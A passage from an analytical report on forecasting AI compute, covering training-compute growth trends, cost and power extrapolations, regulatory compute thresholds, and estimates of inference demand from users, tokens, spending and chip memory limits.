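Researchers plot each model's estimated training compute on a log scale against its release date, and the slope of the best-fitting line gives the annual growth factor, g. For example, Epoch AI estimates that training took 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, released in May 2020, and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023. That is a 67-fold increase in 2.8 years, or about 4.5-fold a year (67^(1/2.8) ≈ 4.5). The doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log g, which is six months when g is 4 and a little over five when g is 5.

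In 2024 Epoch AI fitted trend lines to 333 estimates of training compute for notable models, defined as those that were highly cited, set a record, were widely used or had historical importance. It recommended summarising the trend as growth of 4–5x a year, but the growth rates from the separate fits vary more than that range suggests.

| Models included | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% interval | Growth over five years |
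|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6 | 1,160x |
| Top ten by compute at release | from 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7 | 4,200x |
| Top ten, without two AlphaGo systems | from 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9 | 1,300x |
| Top ten, with them | from 2018 | 3.3x | 2.8–4.1 | 390x |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4–12.2 | 77,000x |
| Top ten language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3 | 3,100x |

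The 9.5x rate is the easiest to discount because it reflects a period of catching up. Language models started small and grew quickly until about 2020, when they caught up with the largest models of other kinds. Since then they have grown at about the same rate as the rest of the frontier, so the 9.5x rate should not be extrapolated beyond that point.

Epoch AI leaves out DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which spent most of their training compute on simulated games of Go, because it considers them untypical of modern machine learning. They used so much compute for 2017 that including them makes growth look faster before that year and slower after it. Leaving them out was reasonable, but reinforcement learning has since become a large part of training language models, so systems that learn by trial and error no longer look so untypical.

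Other choices matter less. Taking the top five models instead of the top twenty barely changes the slope, and Epoch AI later got similar results with starting years from 2017 to 2019. Short periods, however, give much less certain estimates. For notable models released after February 2022, the best estimate was 4.4x, with an interval from 1.5x to 11.8x.

Newer fits are close to the 2024 summary. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed growth of 4.4x a year for notable models. Epoch AI estimates growth of about 5x a year since 2020 for frontier language models, with an interval of 4x to 6x. These fits mostly use the same models, so they are not independent confirmations.

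Epoch AI also ran a fairer test, using only models released before GPT-3 to predict what came after it. In those data, training compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models. Projecting from GPT-3 to GPT-4's release date at these rates gives 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4 lies between the two projections, but they differ ninefold after less than three years.

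### "AI and Compute" and the limit set by cost

The best-known extrapolation of this kind did much worse. OpenAI's 2018 *AI and Compute* found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5x a year. The total increase was 300,000-fold by the time of AlphaGo Zero, the last large system in the data, which took roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP in late 2017. At 11.5x a year, the largest run would have reached about 10²⁶ FLOP when GPT-3 came out in 2020, several hundred times what GPT-3 actually used. By GPT-4's release, the extrapolation would have been several thousand times too high.

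A simple cost calculation would have shown the problem in 2018. OpenAI noted then that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars. If chips deliver about 30% more compute per dollar each year, as EPRI estimates, 11.5x annual growth in compute requires 8.8x annual growth in hardware spending. Starting from $5 million, that spending passes $1 trillion around 2024. Longer runs would have delayed this a little, but not enough to make the forecast plausible.

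The corrections went too far. In 2022 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the training compute of large-scale models grew only 2.3x a year between 2016 and 2022, using a different definition of a large model and a period that began shortly before the AlphaGo systems. Extending that rate from GPT-3 gives 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for March 2023, about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI now dates the slowdown to around 2018. It tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale up quickly until runs passed about 10²² FLOP and needed dedicated clusters. If that is right, OpenAI fitted its line to a one-off period when developers were catching up with available hardware, which is the same mistake as extending the 9.5x rate for language models.

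Cost is still the obvious constraint on the current trend. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) found that the amortised cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016 (interval 2.0x to 3.1x). The cluster that trained Grok 3 cost an estimated $7 billion. At 2.4x a year, a successor in 2030 would cost about $560 billion.

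A forecaster who doubts that anyone will pay this can cap the spending and work back to compute:

compute growth = spending growth × growth in compute per dollar × growth in run length.

If the largest cluster costs $200 billion in 2030, spending grows just under 2x a year from Grok 3's cluster. With another 1.3x a year from better chips and 1.15x from longer runs, compute grows about 3x a year. Over five years that is a 240-fold increase, compared with 1,000-fold at 4x a year and 3,100-fold at 5x. The $200 billion cap is itself a forecast, because spending depends on how much money investors have and how much they expect to earn. A cautious forecast can be as wrong as a bold extrapolation. For example, few people in 2018 would have thought a $7 billion cluster possible by 2025.

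### From operations to gigawatts

Electricity planners need the power a run draws, and power grows more slowly than compute. Newer chips perform more operations per joule, and a longer run spreads the same operations over more days. EPRI therefore divides:

power growth = compute growth ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency).

With historical values of 4x, 1.26x and 1.4x, power grows 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27x a year. This is close to the 2.2x that EPRI measures directly from the peak power of the clusters that trained the largest models.

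For the years to 2030, EPRI keeps compute growth at 4.2x a year but changes its assumptions about efficiency and run length. It assumes efficiency improves by 33% to 52% a year. The lower figure is the average of two historical trends, 26% for a broad set of GPUs and 40% for the leading AI chips. The higher figure adds a doubling over five years from a switch to 8-bit training. EPRI assumes run length grows by 10% to 20% a year, down from 26% to 50% in the past. Drawing all three rates at random from their ranges, it gets a median growth in power of 2.6x a year, with an 80% range of 2.2x to 2.9x. It forecasts that the largest training run will draw 1–2 GW in 2028 and 4–16 GW in 2030, measured as peak power for the whole facility.

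The largest training runs of 2025 drew between 100 and 150 MW. If power draw grows 2.2x a year from the midpoint of 125 MW, it will reach 6.4 GW in 2030, within EPRI's range. A small change in the growth rate or the starting point would change this estimate substantially.

| Growth per year | From 80 MW | From 125 MW | From 150 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.95x | 2.3 GW | 3.5 GW | 4.2 GW |
| 2.2x | 4.1 GW | 6.4 GW | 7.7 GW |
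| 2.6x | 9.5 GW | 14.9 GW | 17.8 GW |
| 2.9x | 16.4 GW | 25.6 GW | 30.8 GW |

The column for 80 MW reproduces the published range of 4–16 GW. EPRI fits its line to the five models with the most compute at each date, then raises it somewhat to approximate the single largest run. The line passes through about 80 MW at the start of 2025, although Grok 3's cluster drew 150 MW. Which figure is the better starting point depends on whether Grok 3 was an outlier or an early sign of faster growth. The published range does not include that uncertainty, and starting from 150 MW nearly doubles both ends.

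The 1.95x rate comes from a dataset of large AI supercomputers, whose power capacity has grown more slowly than EPRI's formula predicts. This approach measures clusters directly, but some of them are used for scientific research and have little to do with commercial models.

EPRI acknowledges the formula's main weakness, which is that its terms depend on one another. Total compute depends partly on run length, so if runs stop getting longer, a developer can either build clusters faster to keep compute on trend, or build at the old pace and accept smaller models than the trend implies. EPRI's higher rates are based on faster building, with power growing 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.1), or about 2.9x a year. If developers build at the old pace, power keeps growing at 2.2x a year and compute grows at only 2.2 × 1.33 × 1.1, or 3.2x.

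Training runs will have to stop lengthening at some point, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a run of more than 14 or 15 months would produce a worse model than one that started later and finished on the same day. If run length grew by 26% a year, it would go from 100 days to 400 in six years, but competition will probably limit it well before then. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2020 to longer runs. If that contribution ended and nothing replaced it, growth would fall from 4.8x a year to about 2.8x.

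A run's power is also a poor guide to the load at any one site. Google DeepMind has trained Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area, so a 10 GW run may not need a 10 GW site. EPRI expects several developers to have runs of similar size under way at once, as well as many smaller ones, so total training load would exceed that of the largest run.

### What a final run leaves out

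When fitting the trend, Epoch AI excludes every model fine-tuned from an existing one, to avoid counting the same compute twice. This worked well while nearly all the compute went into pretraining, but it now leaves out a good deal of training. Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring process rewards its successes. A developer can use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and release a far stronger model on the same pretrained base, and the trend won't include any of that compute.

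Index scores that Anthropic published in December 2026 show how large such gains can be. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Loss can only be compared roughly between the two companies because they measure it on different data, but both comparisons here are between models from the same company.

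In 2025 EPRI argued that reasoning models would not end the growth of training compute, because reinforcement learning also improves with scale and requires its own compute. This may be true of total training compute even if a trend fitted to base models does not continue.

Experiments are a bigger omission. Final runs took under a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each used roughly a third of the world's AI power. Total spending has kept rising since then. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about 4x a year from $433 million in 2023, and OpenAI's about 3x a year.

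Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was still the largest known training run on Epoch AI's July 2026 list, a year after its release. Growth of 4–5x a year would have raised the record to between 2 and 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. A developer may have done such a run without disclosing it, but the trend is no longer of much use to forecasters if they can defend it only by assuming undisclosed runs.

### Anthropic's disclosure

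In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital, the article also says that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan attributes the low compute to rapid algorithmic progress. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute and that some models used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

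The figure apparently includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from McCandlish relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post. If so, the reasoning stage of these particular models does not account for the missing compute. "Most" allows for exceptions, and a reply by Vladimir Nesov suggests that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more.

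The errors are probably concentrated in recent years, because developers published far more about their models in 2020 than they do now. Overestimates concentrated in recent years make the fitted trend too steep, whereas overestimating every model by the same factor would not change the slope. If the estimates are right for 2020 and k times too high for 2026, the fitted growth rate is too high by a factor of about k^(1/6). For k = 3, a fitted 5x a year is really 4.2x, and for k = 10 it is 3.4x. These values of k are only illustrations, since a ceiling on "most" of one company's models can't be plotted as a data point. Anthropic is also only one of several developers, and the estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 depend on a cluster whose size is public. The 4–5x trend therefore still describes the largest runs up to 2025, but it is a doubtful guide to the best models since.

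The hardware formula is sound, but outsiders could still go so wrong with it because they often know only how many chips a company has, not how many a run used. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. At 30% of their 16-bit peak, those chips would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three days. Someone who assumed that Anthropic gave even a fifth of them to one model for 100 days would have estimated 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

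A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 100 days needs about 39,000 H100e at that utilisation, or around 42 MW with current chips and cooling. EPRI's growth rates, applied to 125 MW in 2025, imply 275 to 360 MW for the largest run of 2026. Training most Claude models therefore took much less power than the forecast for the largest run. The largest sites have grown well beyond that forecast, to about 1 GW of IT load each, presumably because developers use them for experiments, several training runs at once and serving users. Extrapolating the size of clusters is therefore a better way to estimate how big a single grid connection might become than extrapolating the size of runs.

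Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute. If other companies did so, forecasters could track R&D compute directly and rely much less on reconstructing final training runs.

### Counting models above a threshold

Regulators use training compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that may pose "systemic risks", and Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point for regulation when it supported California's SB 53. Regulators therefore need to know how many models will exceed a threshold, which a forecast of the single largest run cannot provide.

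Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects each year's largest training run from spending on its cluster, the computing speed a dollar buys and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models are distributed below the largest much as they were between 2010 and 2024, with a few near the top and a long tail of small ones, and adjusts for how many use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. Finally, it projects how many notable models developers will release each year and draws that many at random from the distribution to estimate how many exceed each threshold.

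| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models a year in 2030 | Of these, near the largest | Above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

The investment figures combine trends with judgement. Epoch AI polled 13 of its own staff, and it cut investment in the median and aggressive cases after finding that all the projected runs together would need an implausible amount of power in 2030. The conservative cap already looks too low as a limit on hardware. At $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone has about $25 billion worth of hardware in 2026, though nobody outside the company knows how much of it any one run uses.

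The count covers only models that are public, notable and the product of a new training run, so DeepSeek-R1 and its base model, DeepSeek-V3, count as one. The notability requirement has little effect on the count near the frontier but a large effect far below it. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, of which only 156 qualified as notable. A law that covered every deployed variant would apply to many more models than this count includes.

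Anthropic's disclosure makes the median forecast for 2027 look too high. That forecast assumes that training compute keeps growing 4.6x a year, which would put the largest run at about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by January 2027. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then be little more than 1% of the largest, and many developers could easily afford one. But if developers chose to keep some of the strongest models of 2026 below 10²⁶, being able to afford such a run is weak evidence that a developer will do one. Most developers keep their figures secret, so nobody can yet say how far below 30 the true count is.

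McCandlish concludes that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP will miss some strong models, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June. On Epoch AI's assumptions, which include training runs growing 4.6x a year, a tenfold lower threshold would bring the number of covered models forward by about a year and a half (log 10 ÷ log 4.6). A regulator who adopted it would face roughly as many models in 2027 as the higher threshold would have covered in mid-2028. Slower growth would lengthen this shift, to just over two years at 3x a year.

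## Estimating inference from users, requests and tokens

Inference has no largest run to extrapolate. It consists of billions of small jobs a day, so forecasters usually start from the people who use the models and work towards the chips:

chips needed (FLOP/s) = users × requests per user per second × tokens per request × FLOP per token ÷ utilisation.

Dividing by utilisation accounts for servers that are partly idle. To estimate average electrical power, the forecaster uses energy per token instead of FLOP per token and does not divide by utilisation. The British government's national estimate uses formulas of this kind.

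### Measuring the factors

The number of users is the easiest factor to find and the slowest to change. Companies announce it, and analysts fill the gaps with app-tracking data. *The Evolving Frontier of Future AI Demand*, Ding's forecast for investors based on data from mid-2025, put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion monthly users, 2.3 times the figure a year earlier but with no growth in the latest quarter. Monthly counts are too high for a daily formula because they include people who opened the app only once that month.

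Requests per user depend on what counts as a request. A question to a chatbot usually causes one call to the model, while a task given to an agent causes many, because the model makes a new call each time it reads a file, runs a tool or checks its work. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, gives 20 to 100 turns per task. Multiplying the number of prompts people type, taken from a survey, by the tokens per call, taken from a server log, therefore misses most of the tokens used in agent tasks.

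Tokens per request come from providers' logs. Epoch AI cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, in which the average query has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. Requests from coding agents average around 25,000 input tokens, because an agent sends the model its whole history again at every turn. If each turn adds a tokens, n turns send

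a × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

input tokens in total. Fifty turns of 2,000 tokens come to 2.55 million, although the history itself is only 100,000 tokens long. Operators store the processed history in a cache, so the chips have to process only about 4% of those tokens afresh. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report cache hit rates above 95% for their benchmark of coding-agent work, which this formula reaches at about 40 turns. Token totals that include cached input can thus overstate the arithmetic many times over.

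Compute per token depends on the model. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 32 billion active parameters. At two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter, it needs 64 billion FLOP per token, plus more for attention over the context.

Utilisation is the factor with the weakest evidence. Ding infers from public statements by OpenAI's chief executive that the company ran its GPUs at about 77%, while Berkeley Lab's shipment model uses 20% for inference servers. Using the lower figure nearly quadruples the estimated number of chips needed.

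### A billion people chatting

Suppose that one billion people each send a chatbot eight requests a day, and that each request takes 0.3 Wh. The requests use 2.4 GWh a day, an average of 100 MW, or about a tenth of the power of the 1 GW site in the earlier example.

Epoch AI estimated the 0.3 Wh figure in early 2025 for a typical ChatGPT question. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 Wh, counting idle machines and cooling. Counting only active accelerators gave 0.10 Wh, so the choice of what to count changes the result by more than a factor of two. Google also said that the median prompt had used 33 times as much energy a year earlier.

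Both figures describe short text requests. Epoch AI's 2026 estimates of inference capacity allow a rough calculation of the energy used by longer ones. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs in its GB200 and GB300 systems by the end of 2025. At 2,090 watts each, as at the 1 GW site, and a peak PUE of 1.3, they would draw 9.2 GW. Dividing this power by the number of requests they could serve per second gives the energy per request.

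| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per request | Output tokens a second, all 3.4 million GPUs | Wh per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion | 0.13 |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion | 0.43 |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million | 5.1 |

These figures are minimums for a model of Kimi K2.6's size, because they assume that every server is full. But they also treat each request as new, so they overstate the energy used by agents whose history is cached. Larger models use more energy. GPT-5.5's price per output token is 7.5 times Kimi K2.6's, and Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of the price as gross margin, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to run.

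### From 100 MW to a real fleet

OpenAI, which has roughly a billion users, had far more than 100 MW. According to Epoch AI, the company disclosed capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Some of that capacity is used for research. The consultancy Deloitte puts inference at half of all AI compute in 2025 and two-thirds in 2026. Its source is a January 2025 article by the head of SambaNova, which sells inference chips, so the 2026 figure is an interested party's forecast. Epoch AI estimated that inference's share was a third in August 2025.

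If between a third and a half of OpenAI's capacity served users, that was 0.6 to 0.95 GW. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which Epoch AI thinks would add around 25% to OpenAI's total compute, or nearly 0.5 GW. Together, these would put the inference fleet at about 1.1 to 1.4 GW, 11 to 14 times the result of the chat example.

Spare capacity explains part of the gap, because the 100 MW is an average draw and the fleet figures are capacities. An inference server that works 20% of the time draws about 32% of its rated power on average, so an average draw of 100 MW requires about 310 MW of servers. If the 0.3 Wh leaves out the power that servers draw while idle, the figure rises to about 625 MW.

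Long reasoning probably accounts for much of the rest. Deloitte says that "long thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, uses more than 100 times the compute of a simple request. That estimate comes from Nvidia, which has an interest in a high figure. But even if 5% of the billion users' requests took only 20 times the usual energy, average power would almost double. At 100 times, it would be about six times as high, while the median request would still take 0.3 Wh.

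Agents add demand that barely depends on the number of chat users. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. That is 23.5 million tokens per person per day, the equivalent of about 900 coding-agent requests. Roughly 14 million software engineers worldwide use AI every day. If all of them used it as heavily as Meta's staff, serving them with a model like Kimi K2.6 would take about 250 MW. Some of Apple's engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Serving all 14 million engineers at that rate would take 6.3 GW.

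| Load | Average power | Server capacity needed |
|---|---|---|
| One billion chat users | 100 MW | 0.3 GW |
| The same, with 5% of requests taking 20 times the energy | 195 MW | 0.6 GW |
| The same, with 5% of requests taking 100 times the energy | 595 MW | 1.9 GW |
| Chat users plus 14 million engineers at Meta's rate | 350 MW | 1.1 GW |
| Chat users plus 14 million engineers at Apple's limit | 6.4 GW | 20 GW |

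The last row requires ten times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025 to serve 1.4% more users. The Apple figure is a spending limit that few people may reach, so the row is best read as an upper bound.

Other inference load comes from requests that no user typed. Google generates AI summaries for ordinary searches, and O'Reilly's *This Week in AI* describes single tasks that turn into dozens of model calls when an agent starts other agents to help. Images and video are harder to include because there is no good public figure for their energy per request. Ding's forecast puts them at about a third of all AI compute in 2025 and more than half by the end of 2026. If the 2025 share is right, a forecast that leaves out images and video should be raised by about half.

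### Counting tokens instead of users

Forecasters don't need to estimate the number of users if companies disclose how many tokens they process. Google said in 2026 that it was serving 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, probably counting both input and output. Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimated the world total at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or 5 billion a second. Both figures had been growing about tenfold a year.

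These totals produce the same shortfall as the chat example. Using the energy figures above, 5 billion tokens a second would take 260 to 720 MW, depending on the length of the requests. That is 3% to 8% of what the Blackwell GPUs alone could draw. If every token came from a model that needed as much compute as GPT-5.5, and the servers were busy 20% of the time, the 3% would rise to about half of the Blackwell fleet. That assumes models that are too large, since many of Google's tokens must come from small models that write search summaries.

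A token total alone is therefore a poor guide to fleet size, and the error is hard to estimate without knowing which models generated the tokens, how much of the input was cached and how full the servers were. The total's growth rate is more useful if the workload mix stays the same, but the mix has been changing quickly. Quilici and colleagues say that long agent sessions have come to dominate production inference since November 2025.

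### From spending to power

The business variant of the formula starts from money:

capacity = AI spending × share that pays for compute ÷ yearly operating cost per watt.

OpenAI's spending and capacity give an estimate of the last term. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged 1.13 GW over the year, so each watt cost about $14 a year. Rental prices give the same figure: at $1.34 an hour, the estimate for Meta used earlier, the 1.21 million H100e at the 1 GW site would rent for $14.2 billion a year, or about $14 per watt.

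In testimony, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion. At an operating cost of $14 per watt per year, this pays for an average of 3.5 GW. Outside forecasts had OpenAI reaching 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. Growth at a constant percentage rate from 1.9 to 5.5 GW would average 3.4 GW, which is close to the estimate from spending. But GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and if OpenAI had paid the higher price for all its compute, $50 billion would have bought an average of only 2.7 GW.

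The method is weaker when it starts from what customers pay for AI, because the share spent on compute is usually a guess. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If it had spent half of that revenue on inference, its inference capacity would have grown from 0.3 to 1.1 GW in three months. But its whole compute bill for the quarter was reportedly about $3 billion, or $12 billion a year. By the end of the quarter, Anthropic must therefore have been spending less than half of its revenue on inference, though some of the compute that serves its customers appears in Amazon's and Google's accounts.

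Market totals need the same caution. O'Reilly puts 2026 spending on "AI-optimized cloud infrastructure" at more than $42 billion, including about $23 billion for inference. At $14 a watt, the inference spending would pay for 1.6 GW worldwide. But OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion, so the market category must leave out most of what the largest developers buy.

### Heavy users and the mean

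Spending data also show how unevenly people use AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the user at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Willison (2026) describes a chart that shows the same median near zero in February and about $150 in June. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this spending has recently been doubling roughly every month, which fits the rise from $150 to $600.

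The August figures imply a minimum for the mean. If a tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 each, they added at least $700 to the average across all researchers. The 40% between the median and the 90th percentile used at least $600 each, which adds at least another $240. The mean was therefore at least $940, more than 50% above the median, and probably much higher. A forecaster who multiplied the median by the number of researchers would have missed at least a third of the total.

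If half of the $600 is the cost of compute, the median researcher used $300 of compute a day in August, which takes about 7.8 kW of capacity at an operating cost of $14 per watt per year. The average person in the chat example needs 0.3 W, so one such researcher needs as much capacity as about 25,000 people chatting. About 40,000 users like this would need as much as the billion people in that example. This estimate is rough, because list prices are a poor guide to OpenAI's own costs, and OpenAI's researchers presumably don't pay for tokens from their own budgets. But even if the estimate were about 25 times too high, a million such users would need as much capacity as the billion people chatting.

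An agent also keeps working when its user does not, so its use isn't limited by how fast people read, as chatbot use is. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That is nearly 25 hours of agent time, or about one agent running round the clock for each researcher.

Usage per person can change quickly while the number of users stays almost the same. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median active user among its research staff used 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The multiple was 32 for customer support, 27 for engineering and 13 for lawyers. Ordinary chat made up almost none of the total by then. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) cites a study in which Codex, OpenAI's agent product, accounted for 99.8% of employees' output tokens.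 OpenAI's employees are among the earliest and heaviest users in the world, so their usage can't simply be multiplied by the number of office workers.

### Why FLOP is a poor unit for inference

Memory speed often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does, because the chip has to reread the parameters and the stored history for every token it generates. Epoch AI models the time for each stage as the longer of the arithmetic time and the memory transfer time.

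For a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs that runs Kimi K2.6 with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per request, the arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds for each user whom the rack serves at once. The memory transfers take 869 milliseconds plus 0.5 for each user, because all users share one reading of the parameters:

time per batch = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds,

where B is the number of users in the batch. With 100 users, the arithmetic would take 150 milliseconds and the memory takes 919. The rack writes about 109,000 tokens a second and uses only 16% of its arithmetic speed, and it can't go any faster without more users. At about 870 users the two times are equal, and the rack writes about 667,000 tokens a second. Its FLOP/s rating is the same in both cases.

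Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 benchmark runs and found that chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory speed. At those speeds, the rack's maximum falls to about 400,000 tokens a second.

Comparing Nvidia's H100 and H200 isolates the effect of memory on inference. The two chips have the same arithmetic speed, so they are identical in H100-equivalents, but the H200 has more and faster memory. It serves up to 1.9 times as many tokens on one 70-billion-parameter model, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the investment firm Wing.

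Epoch AI designed the Inference Performance Index for this problem. The index, introduced in Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, rates chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by FLOP/s. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales to reach the growth rates given earlier, 4.6-fold a year for agentic inference and 2.6-fold for 8-bit capacity. Using FLOP to project how much agent work the world's chips can do would have given an estimate 44% too low after one year, and too low by a factor of three after two years if the difference persisted.

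At the faster rate of tenfold a year, demand would close a tenfold gap with supply in a little over two years if capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in May 2026, and in three years if capacity grows 4.6-fold. The November figure does not simply replace the May figure, because the May figure measured single requests to a fixed model and the November figure measures agentic work, but agents account for most of the growth in demand.

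Energy per token is just as hard to derive from FLOP. NVIDIA says that its GB300 racks support up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though this is a best case from the company selling them. The GB200, the generation before the GB300, has only about 1.75 times the H100's peak arithmetic per watt, so most of a gain near 20 times must come from something other than peak arithmetic per watt.

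Ding's forecast shows that measuring demand in FLOP can understate the need for chips. It puts the world's AI demand for 2025, including training, at 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The chips in operation that year, about 10 million H100e on average, could have performed about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the forecast were a good measure of the need for chips, 98% of that capacity would have been unnecessary, yet developers were complaining of shortages that year.

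### Cheaper tokens and total use

Falling costs should reduce the compute needed for a given amount of work, but they also encourage people to use more. Economists call this the rebound effect. Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. If the price of a token is proportional to the compute c that it takes, then

total compute ∝ c^(1 − ε).

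If ε is 0.5, a tenfold fall in c raises token use 3.2-fold and cuts compute by more than two thirds. If ε is 1.5, token use rises 32-fold and compute 3.2-fold. If ε is 1, compute stays the same. Staff who always spend the whole of a fixed budget have an elasticity of 1. For example, an Apple engineer who spends the full $300 a day can buy 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6.

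The elasticity ε is difficult to estimate from past data because it is not obvious which price to use. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Conffab's speaker gives a fall of 10- to 100-fold over six to eighteen months. Token use grew about tenfold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the growth in use by the logarithm of the fall in price gives an elasticity of about 1.05 for the 9-fold decline and 0.34 for the 900-fold one, so with the same tenfold growth, falling prices could either leave total compute roughly unchanged or reduce it.

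Few customers buy a fixed level of performance, however. Many move to the newest model, whose price falls more slowly than the price of a given level of performance. GPT-4o was 4 to 6 times cheaper than GPT-4 at launch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost half as much as Claude 2. The ratio of tokens to compute is a better guide to how much compute providers used per token. If tokens grew tenfold while the world's computing power tripled, and inference kept the same share of it, compute per token fell about 3.3-fold. That gives an elasticity of 1.9, well into the range where efficiency gains raise total compute.

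The calculation wrongly attributes all of the growth to cheaper tokens. Token use would have grown even at constant prices, because models got better, agents became useful and more people signed up. If these changes account for half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, or 3.2-fold a year, the elasticity falls from 1.9 to 0.96. Choosing between these two values requires an experiment that changes the price while the models stay the same, and none of these figures comes from one.

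Events in 2026 suggest that improvements in models affect demand more than price does. Developers bought far more compute even though GPU rental prices rose by about 30%. The median OpenAI researcher went from almost no agent use in February to more than $600 a day by mid-August, far too quickly for falling prices to explain. In terms of the earlier formula, the whole demand curve D(p) moved outwards.

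A forecast that holds requests per user fixed misses growth in use by existing users. Ding expected demand for language models to stabilise in the United States as user growth slowed, and forecast that global compute demand from these models would roughly double in 2026. This was a reasonable reading of the chat market, since ChatGPT's user numbers had gone flat, but the extra use came from existing users who gave the models much longer tasks.

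It is safer to forecast chat users and agent users separately, with their own growth rates for tokens per person. In five years, agent use will probably be limited by how much employers are willing to spend on each worker's tokens, and the business variant can use that figure directly. If ten million workers each had a token budget of $300 a day for 230 working days a year, and half of it paid for compute, they would need about 25 GW. At $30 a day, they would need 2.5 GW. Nobody yet knows which budget is closer to what an ordinary employer will pay. The billion chat users would change either total very little.

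## Asking users what they will need

Forecasters can estimate demand for compute by asking users how much they will need. Governments that run computers for researchers rely on this method because scientists pay little or nothing to use the machines, so there are no sales figures to extrapolate. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one GPU working for one hour.

### From answers to a national total

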